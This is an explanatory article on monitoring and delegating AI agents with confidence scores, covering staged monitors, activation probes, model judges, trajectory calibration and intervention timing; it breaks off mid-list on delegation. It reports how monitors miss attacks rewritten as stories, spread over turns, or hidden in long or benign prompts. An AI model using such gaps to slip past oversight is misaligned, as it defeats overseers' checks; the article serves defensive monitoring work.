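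## Using confidence to monitor more output than people can check

A company whose AI agents take a million actions a month can't have people look at every action, and running a highly capable model over all of them may cost too much. One solution is to review the actions in stages:

1. A cheap monitor scores every action for how likely it is to be harmful or wrong.
2. Actions with clearly low scores go ahead. A stronger model examines doubtful actions and any for which a mistake would be very costly.
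3. People review the actions that the stronger model flags or can't settle.

The cost rules for handing over a single case still apply, but people can now review only a fixed number of cases each month. The scores therefore have to rank the cases most worth reviewing first.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and that a monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 950 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones. Only 8.7% of the flagged actions are harmful, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

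If people have time to review 2,000 actions, the number of harmful ones they find depends on how they choose:

| How people choose 2,000 actions | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|
| At random from all actions | 2 |
| At random from flagged actions | 174 |
| Highest scores first | 800 |

The last row assumes that 800 of the 2,000 highest-scoring actions are harmful. The monitor's error rates don't guarantee this, because two monitors that both catch 95% of harmful actions with a 1% false alarm rate can rank their flagged actions very differently. A buyer with a fixed review budget should therefore ask what share of harmful actions a monitor catches within that budget, which in this example corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 0.12%.

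A stronger model can shorten the queue further. Suppose it examines all 10,940 flagged actions and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 1,355 actions, of which 855, or 63%, are harmful. People can review them all and still have time for 645 others, and the stronger model has examined only about 1% of the original million. The 5% figure should come from a test on flagged actions, because harmless actions that the monitor wrongly flagged are probably harder than average for the stronger model to classify too.

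The share of flagged actions that are harmful also depends on how common harm is, even if the monitor stays the same:

| Harmful actions per million | Actions flagged | Share of flagged actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 19,400 | 49% |

With 10,000 harmful actions, even a perfect monitor would leave at least 8,000 unreviewed, because people can only look at 2,000.

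A change in the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, also spoils calibration. Suppose that 40% of the actions with a score of 40% are harmful when the base rate is 1 in 1,000. If harmful actions become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, only about 6% of the actions with that score will be harmful. A rule that sends every action above 30% to a person would then mostly waste that person's time. The ranking stays the same, so people who review the 2,000 highest scores are still checking the actions ranked most likely to be harmful.

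If all the scores drift upwards together, a ranked queue is unaffected but a fixed threshold produces more false alarms. A rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 3% would increase the number of flagged actions to about 31,000. Drift in the scores for only one kind of action is worse for a ranked queue. If agents start using a new tool and the monitor gives 2,000 of its harmless commands the highest scores, those commands fill the queue and people find no harmful actions.

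### Doubt about an answer and doubt about a verdict

The working model's confidence is its estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. The monitor's score is an estimate of how likely the work is to be harmful or wrong. If the score is a calibrated probability, 50% indicates the most uncertainty, while 1% and 99% both indicate high confidence.

Either model can be sure when the other is not. An agent may be almost certain that a command will delete the intended folder, while the monitor can't tell whether the user allowed the deletion. A model may also be unsure of a difficult translation that the monitor confidently rates as harmless.

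The right response depends on which model has low confidence. If it is the working model, the task needs more information or someone who knows the subject. Cases where the monitor has low confidence need a better judge, who may have to check what the user authorised. A team that reviews only the working model's low-confidence answers will miss harmful actions that the model took with high confidence. If people review only the cases where the monitor has low confidence, the team needs a separate rule, such as blocking the action, for cases the monitor classifies as harmful with high confidence.

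### Probes as a first stage

Probes need almost no compute to run, which makes them good first-stage monitors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could do serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. The probes estimate how much is at stake, which differs from both kinds of doubt. GPT-4o generated the training conversations, and the test conversations came from six other collections, including medical records and messages about mental health.

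The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so about 98% of the flags at this threshold would be correct. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes, the same error rates would make about 4% of the flags correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. A first stage can have a much higher false alarm rate, because each false alarm only triggers another check. Even at a rate of 20%, it would filter out four-fifths of the low-stakes conversations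 before the next stage.

In their two-stage system, the conversations with probe scores closest to the median also go to a language model, and the system averages the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as running that model on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters also improved the results, even though it performed worse alone than the probe did, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The two-stage system performed almost as well as the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, and used much less computation.

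Treating the conversations with scores near the median as the doubtful cases makes sense only when about half of all conversations are high-stakes. If only 1 in 1,000 is high-stakes, the conversation with the median score is almost certainly harmless, and the developer should choose cases near the decision threshold instead.

Single words caused the probe to make errors. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe could also give a lower score to a request for ways to harass people when it was hidden in a request for a Barcelona itinerary. Training the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved its performance significantly.

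### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, with the probe they chose for further tests.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
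|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate short security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% |

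The weighted error counts some mistakes more than others, so it differs from the share of requests that a monitor misjudges. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the researchers wanted to flag almost no ordinary requests. A false alarm on a legitimate security question counts less than a missed attack.

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Its weaknesses also differed from Flash's, so the researchers combined the two. The combined system used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the rest to Flash. When it sent 8% of requests to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either monitor alone. A cheaper version still had a lower error than Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

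Past a certain point, sending more requests to the language model made the results worse. This suggests that the probe's most confident verdicts were more reliable than the language model's on the same requests. But the uncertainty ranges of most versions overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

Flash never receives an attack that the probe confidently rates as harmless, so the whole system misses it. A simpler probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, where a harmful request may be one sentence among hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code. The chosen probe instead uses the highest score in any short stretch of text.

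### Model judges that pass on doubtful cases

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a staged system for a different task, choosing the better of two AI-written answers. A small model judges each pair first. If its confidence that people would agree with its choice is too low, the system sends the pair to a stronger model. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the system leaves the pair for people to judge.

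To estimate this confidence, the researchers show the model a few choices made by one person and ask it to judge the new pair. They can repeat this with examples from other people and average the probabilities. On one collection of chatbot answers, using five sets of examples instead of taking the probability of GPT-4's answer directly reduced ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

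The system sets its thresholds using about 500 comparisons that people have judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and gradually relaxes it. At each step, it calculates a cautious upper limit on how often the model disagrees with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds the chosen target. The method guarantees that the final threshold meets the target for at least 90% of the sets of judged comparisons someone might collect, provided that new comparisons come from the same source.

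The table shows results for real conversations with chatbots and a target of 80% agreement, averaged over 1,000 random divisions of the data. Costs are relative to using GPT-4 for everything, which is set to 1.

| Judges | Share of pairs judged | Agreement with people on those pairs | Runs that met the target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 100% | 77.8% | 13.9% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in stages | 77.6% | 80.2% | 90.5% | 0.215 |
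| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 in stages | 68.3% | 80.3% | 90.8% | 0.126 |

In 1,000 comparisons, GPT-4's judgments alone would differ from people's about 222 times. The staged system that includes GPT-4 would judge 776 of the comparisons, differ from people on about 154 of those, and leave the other 224 undecided. The cost figures cover only the models, not the time people would spend on those 224.

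The pairs that the system declined to judge were also harder for people. In a sample where three to five people judged each pair, an average of 82% chose the majority answer on the declined pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the system judged. A single person's verdict is therefore less reliable on a declined pair.

The results also show why a confidence score needs testing before it is used to set a threshold. With a target of 85% agreement, the researchers tried accepting GPT-4's choice whenever its confidence was at least 85%. This covered 95% of pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of runs. The lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled comparisons also met it on the test set in only 54% of runs, because chance often made the labelled set look easier than the test set. Jung and colleagues' cautious limit met the target in 91% of runs.

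More elaborate confidence estimates can use up the savings. With the same 85% target, using five sets of examples instead of one raised the share of pairs the staged system judged from 60.9% to 63.2%. But it also raised the cost from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of asking GPT-4 once about every pair.

### Work that models can't yet judge

Passing a case to a stronger model helps only if that model can judge the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by having models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred, using 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

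Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

The 77% figure overstates how consistent people usually are, because the test includes only pairs with a clear preference. When researchers first scored the proposals alone, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. Each then discussed the proposals with a colleague and revised the scores. After the discussion, agreement was 49% for preferences regardless of confidence and 68% for those held with strong confidence. For preferences held with strong confidence before the discussion, it was 59%. If a pipeline sends this kind of work to one person working alone, the next reviewer might well reverse the verdict.

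Some of the models' errors came from judging how well a proposal answered the question it was generated from, which the researchers had told them not to focus on. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs improved by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

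Models do much better at research tasks with measurable results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, using computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments and learning from their results is a different skill from predicting which proposal a researcher will prefer, so the two findings are compatible. They suggest that a review pipeline should run a test wherever one can settle the matter, and should not rely on a model's opinion of work that has no measurable result.

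### When models agree because they make the same mistakes

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A monitor judges 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones correctly. It approves 64 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so 94% of the answers it approves are right.

Now suppose that 10 of the model's 20 errors come from misconceptions that the monitor shares. The monitor approves all 10, plus 2 of the other 10 wrong answers. It now approves 76 answers, of which 12 are wrong, so only 84% are right, little better than the 80% the model achieved without a monitor. The two models also agree on 76 answers instead of 68, so someone who judged the system by its rate of agreement would think it had improved.

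Models trained on similar text are likely to share some misconceptions, and the tendency to overvalue answers to the question in *TASTE* shows that they can also share biases in judgement. Adding a third model to a vote won't remove a bias that all three share. When agents review their own code, as they do on nearly half of the engineering teams in Kerner's report, the errors in writing and reviewing it are even more likely to overlap.

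Different models don't share all their errors, though. When Tan and colleagues compared two models, the larger one rarely repeated the smaller one's consistent mistakes. The gains from combining probes with language models also suggest that two kinds of monitor can catch more than either alone. A developer can measure the overlap on graded cases by counting how many of the working model's errors the monitor approves. The monitor's overall accuracy doesn't measure this overlap, since most of the cases it gets right may be ones the working model also got right.

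### Random checks of confident cases

If people review only flagged cases, they never see the harmful ones that the monitor rated as safe. In the opening example, 50 harmful actions remain among the 989,060 that the monitor didn't flag. The company would have no record of these misses, whether there were 50 or 5,000. People therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

Random checks are good at detecting common errors. Suppose a model gives many answers 99% confidence but is wrong on 5% of them. People who check 300 of these answers at random would find about 15 errors instead of the expected 3, which is strong evidence of overconfidence. Random checks also work when the model and its monitor share a misconception, as long as the people checking the answers don't share it.

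Rare harm is much harder to measure this way. A random check of 1,000 unflagged actions has about a 5% chance of including any of the 50 harmful ones. If reviewers find none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 harmful actions. To be 95% sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 actions and find no harmful ones. Testing the monitor on a collection of known attacks, like the one Kramár and colleagues used, gives a better estimate of how many rare harms it misses, provided that real attacks resemble those in the collection.

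Random checks also supply the labels that thresholds depend on. The labelled comparisons in *Trust or Escalate* included pairs on which the judge was confident, so the paper could calculate how often people agreed with those choices. A company that kept labels only for the cases it had passed to people couldn't calculate this, and it would have no examples of the monitor's confident misses for retraining.

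The people who do these checks should reach their own verdict before they see the monitor's, since participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues agreed with the model's answer 82% of the time. Adding random checks can leave only a little more harm undetected. If the company set aside 200 of its 2,000 reviews for random checks, these would replace reviews of the 200 lowest-ranked actions in the queue. With a monitor that ranks well, fewer than 80 of those actions would be harmful, and people would still find more than 720 of the 800 harmful actions.

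## Why confidence is harder to estimate over a long task

An agent that fixes a software bug may read a dozen files, edit three of them and run the tests several times before it reports back. Researchers call this sequence of actions and observations a trajectory. Someone deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised needs to know how likely the whole task is to succeed. Most confidence methods apply to one answer, which for an agent is a single step. Even if the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated, it is hard to work out from it how likely the whole task is to succeed.

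### From one step to fifty

Suppose that each step has a 99% chance of being right, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting all 50 steps of a 50-step task right is then 0.99^50, or about 61%. To raise that chance to 90%, each step would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

Small calibration errors also compound over many steps. If an agent states 99% confidence in each step but is right 97% of the time, multiplying its stated figures gives a 61% chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right, while the true chance is 22%.

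These calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is rarely true of an agent, because each step builds on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes two steps, both of which succeed if a single flip of a fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, both confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task can never succeed.

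The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

chance of success = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T

Here T is the number of steps, and each s is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. In the first coin example, the second step is certain to succeed once the first has, so the result is 0.5 × 1, or 50%. In the other example, it is 0.5 × 0, or 0%. The formula is exact no matter how the steps depend on each other, as long as the task succeeds only when every step does. It doesn't hold for an agent that can go back and repair a mistake.

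A developer could avoid this problem by counting a step as successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards. The formula would then be exact for these agents too, but nobody can observe during a run whether a successful ending is still possible. The success probabilities of late steps are also hard to measure because few runs reach those steps without a failure. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 81 of 1,000 recorded runs reach the 50th step without a failure.

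Multiplying the confidences for single steps can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low. It is too high when the model is overconfident about single steps, and too low when errors tend to occur in the same runs, because more runs then have no errors. Lin and colleagues measured both effects in 150 chains of four mathematics problems, with each chain answered in one conversation. Multiplying the model's stated confidences gave an average of 84%, and multiplying its actual accuracies gave 37%. The model got all four problems right in 42% of chains. Overconfidence thus raised the estimate by 47 percentage points, while dependence between the steps lowered it by only 5.

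Dependence between steps mattered more in longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying one model's success rates for each of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of getting them all right, but the model did so 62% of the time.

### How stated confidence drifts during a run

A developer can ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, instead of combining its confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could search for an article or give its answer. The researchers compared the agent's 954 estimates with the final results. In the table, a negative gap means the agent was underconfident. The last column shows the gap after a single recalibration of all the estimates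 together.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +0.320 | +0.414 |

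The agent was underconfident at the start and increasingly overconfident later. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all 954 estimates was only 0.125, because early and late errors partly cancelled out. Recalibration cut the ECE to 0.028, but the gap at step 4 hardly changed, and the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew. Only 99 of the estimates came from step 4 or later, so they had little influence on the correction. A supervisor who relied on the overall figure would overtrust the agent most in the runs that were going badly.

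Longer runs failed more often in this experiment. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time. The agent lowered its confidence estimates after step 3, but by much less than the success rate fell.

Because length is so informative, Lin and colleagues compared the agent's estimates with a formula that used only the step number. The formula had an ECE of 0.046, much better than the agent's 0.125, but it barely separated success from failure, with an AUROC of 0.562. The agent's AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.591. Adding the total length of the run raised the formula's AUROC to 0.645, but nobody knows the total length while the agent is still working, so an evaluation that includes it makes a monitor look better than it could be in use.

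Lin and colleagues caution that these runs provide limited evidence. Two-thirds had exactly three steps, and only 15 reached step 6. The differences between the agent's estimates and the step-number formula were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

The late overconfidence appeared in every model they tested. They repeated the experiment on the same questions with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered more of them correctly (71.7%, compared with 65.7%) but was worse calibrated, with an overall ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.245 early in the runs to 0.608 late in them, though the late figure comes from only 13 estimates.

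The household tasks provide a longer test, with up to 50 steps. Two smaller models attempted 134 different tasks several times each.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Gap in the first ten steps | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Gap in the last ten steps | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| AUROC of the agent's estimates | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |

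Here the step number predicted the outcome clearly better than the agent's own estimates did, because successful runs ended early and failing ones continued towards the limit. Llama tended to give higher chances of success in runs that failed, so its estimates ranked runs worse than chance. Recalibration brought its ECE below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every run the same low probability, which resulted in an AUROC of 0.498.

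The agents' confidence in their individual steps was too low on average throughout the household runs, while their estimates for the whole task were far too high. A developer who checks one of these signals therefore can't assume that the other is equally good or bad. The evidence for long runs still comes from one simulation and two small models, and a technical fault removed 96 of Llama's runs from the analysis.

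### Estimators built for whole runs

Several methods try to improve on simple multiplication. Lin and colleagues describe SAUP, which learns to give more weight to uncertainty in the steps that matter most in the current situation. For example, doubt about which file to delete would count for more than doubt about how to word a search. Another method, UProp, samples alternative decisions at each step and separates the uncertainty of the present decision from the uncertainty carried over from earlier ones. A third treats the run as a series of moves between states such as "searching" and "stuck", and calculates the chance of success from each state.

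Simpler ways to summarize confidence over a run use the last step's confidence, the average across steps, or the lowest at any step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes the lowest because one failed step can ruin a run, however confident the agent was about the other steps. In its household tests, the last step's confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for the average.

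A developer with graded runs can instead learn the summary from them. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features of a run from its token probabilities, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its value at the start and end, and the number of steps. A formula like the one used for a linear probe then converts these features into a probability of success. The table gives ECE and then AUROC on three sets of questions that agents answered with tools. The middle column uses the average token probability of the last step after temperature scaling.

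| Questions | Stated confidence | Last step, rescaled | Learned from the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison for the learned method, because both use graded runs and stated confidence doesn't. On the factual questions, rescaling the last step gave almost all of the improvement in calibration, and the rest of the run mainly helped with ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the learned method nearly removed the calibration error but was only slightly better at telling which runs had succeeded.

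The method needs token probabilities, but not many graded runs. With 100 to 400 graded runs, the simple formula had lower and steadier errors than neural networks trained on the same task. A version trained on several sets of tasks also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods tested on GAIA, which was not in its training data.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well the methods for single answers work when adapted to whole runs. They used five models on four sets of tasks in which an agent talks to a user and calls tools, such as changing an airline booking. The adapted methods were:

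- token probabilities, combined across the turns of the run;
- agreement between the run and three further attempts at the same task;
- the model's own judgement of the finished transcript.

Long tasks need a different definition of agreement between runs, because two successful runs may share hardly any text. One definition compares the kinds of action taken in each run. If the system looked up an order, issued a refund and wrote to the customer in one run, but only looked up the order and wrote to the customer in another, the runs share two of three kinds of action and score 0.67. Another definition uses a separate model to judge whether the two runs reached the same outcome.

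These two measures of agreement usually ranked highest. The model's own judgement was the best of the methods that need little compute in most settings. The usefulness of token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined them. For Qwen3.5-9B on telephone support tasks, the probability of the first turn had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than chance, while the average over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73. A developer who used the first-turn probability would have sent reviewers mostly to successful runs. No method worked reliably for every model and task, and with only 50 to 200 tasks in each set, many of the differences could be due to chance.

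Measuring agreement also means carrying out the whole task four times, which is expensive for long tasks and sometimes impossible. Lin and colleagues point out that a run that deletes a file or sends a message changes the agent's situation, so repeating it doesn't measure the same thing. Developers could use a simulated copy of the environment if they have one.

### Predicting success before starting

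A forecast made before the work begins would be the most useful for delegation, since it could be used to decide who gets the task. Kadavath and colleagues showed that models can learn to predict whether they will answer a question correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can do this for programming tasks without special training.

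The researchers first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, though newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones.

In the next experiment, the researchers offered the models nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and so would declining every one. A model that predicted its successes perfectly would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

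The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, but they learned from them to very different degrees. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It improved mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and became hardly any better at choosing the right ones. GPT-4.1 remained as overconfident as before, and its profit stayed close to zero.

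All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success should accept an even bet, and its mistake is the estimate of 70%. Better estimates would therefore probably improve the decisions even if the models kept making them the same way.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made success and failure easier to tell apart. Their confidence then rose slowly on problems they went on to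 fail, and the gap in confidence shrank again. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest ones may predict their own behavior more accurately. But greater capability alone doesn't seem to guarantee this. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether models could predict other things about their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a question or whether it would be difficult for them. The models generally did badly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better.

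Direct training is more promising. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent at every step for how close its stated confidence is to the final result of the task. It uses a proper scoring rule, as Damani and colleagues did for single answers. The paper reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of success or failure in several environments.

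### When stepping in helps

Even with a perfect forecast of failure, the decision to hand a task over also depends on whether a stronger model could still complete it. Suppose two runs each have an 80% chance of failing, success is worth 10, and handing the task to a stronger model costs 2. Continuing is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 in both cases. In the first run, the agent has been searching in the wrong folder, and the stronger model would succeed 80% of the time, so handing over is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6. In the second, the agent has overwritten data that the task needs, and the stronger model would succeed only 10% of the time, so handing over is worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1.

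The intervention advantage is the value of intervening minus the value of continuing. It is +4 in the first run and −3 in the second, although the risk of failure is the same in both. A rule that hands over whenever the risk exceeds a threshold must treat the two runs alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Such a rule, like Chow's, works well only if the benefit of handing over rises with the risk.

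*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Ordinary records show only what happened after the action the agent took, so the researchers replayed household tasks up to a chosen point and tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. This let them calculate regret, which is how much worse the chosen option turned out than the best one.

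A controller that learned to predict failure had an average regret of 0.513, while one that learned to predict the value of handing over had an average regret of 0.094. Both used the same information, kind of model and method of setting thresholds. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the risk score could not distinguish these cases. Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged, because it kept the runs in the same order.

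The expert in that comparison was close to ideal, so the researchers also tested a real one, letting a small agent hand over to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over in 35% of runs, and 45% of its runs succeeded. A controller that acted on the risk of failure handed over in 48% of runs, but only 37% of its runs succeeded.

The advantage was small on mathematics and general knowledge questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its work and answer again. Knowing when to intervene helps little if the intervention rarely changes the result. The training data also came from tasks that the researchers could replay exactly, which isn't possible for most real work. However, a quarter of the intervention data was enough for 92% of the benefit.

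Interventions can also do harm by disrupting runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a monitor that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the monitor predicted that a run would fail, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On HotpotQA questions, this lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%. GLM-4.7 did about as well with the same monitor as without it.

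The effect depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention raises the success rate only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it ruins. In a pilot with household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervention helps only if more than 82% of tasks fail. With a failure rate of 89%, the predicted gain is about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same intervention would have lowered its success rate by 22 percentage points.

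Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot on 50 tasks before using any intervention. The full test on 202 tasks confirmed a small gain of 2.8 points. But when an agent succeeds on only about five of 50 tasks, the pilot gives a very rough estimate of how many successes the intervention turns into failures. A pilot of that size is better at detecting a large harm than at confirming a small benefit.

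### Warnings that come too late

The value of intervening usually falls as a run goes on, because there is more to undo and less time to do it. This can happen quickly. In Lin and colleagues' household runs that included a wrong step, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama, and the agents' average confidence in that action was about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 8–10% of them succeeded, because the repair used up too many of the 50 steps.

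A useful warning must therefore come early, and early warnings are the hardest to get right. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web for hard-to-find answers. Five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the run, all of them were still below 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help.

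Suppose 62 of 100 runs will fail, the average rate in these tests, and the system gives a warning when confidence is below a threshold. An 80% threshold at the halfway point would produce about 57 warnings, 18 of them for runs that were going to succeed. A 90% threshold at the end would produce about 54 warnings, only 6 of them false.

The researchers attribute the difficulty to agents' frequent changes of direction. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, and dropped that approach two steps later. The 70% was its confidence in that partial search, so it gave little indication of whether the whole run would succeed. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the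 average was 8.5. Confidence began to predict the result only after the last change.

Early warnings were better in command-line programming tasks. Halfway through these tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 in the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands create and change files, which makes it harder to start again in another direction, and agents did change direction less often. If they are right, early confidence is more informative when early mistakes are harder to undo.

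For web research, they recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. They compared this with making the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops during the run. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers on all three sets of questions and with both models they tried.

Restarting works for an agent that only searches and reads web pages, because there is nothing to undo. A developer can also restore a coding agent's files from a copy, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. An action like that has to be checked before the agent takes it, even if the agent's confidence estimate would be much more accurate at the end of the run.

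## How much authority to delegate to an AI agent

An agent that drafts and sends replies to customers has much more authority than one that only drafts them, even though the tasks are almost the same, because a sent reply can commit the company to a price. Someone who delegates work to an agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take, which accounts and data it may use, and who checks the results, as well as what the task is.

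### Authority as well as tasks

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority and responsibility along with the work. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, lists features of a task that should affect how much authority goes with it. These are the ones that bear most on the use of confidence estimates:

- Criticality is how serious the consequences of failure would be.
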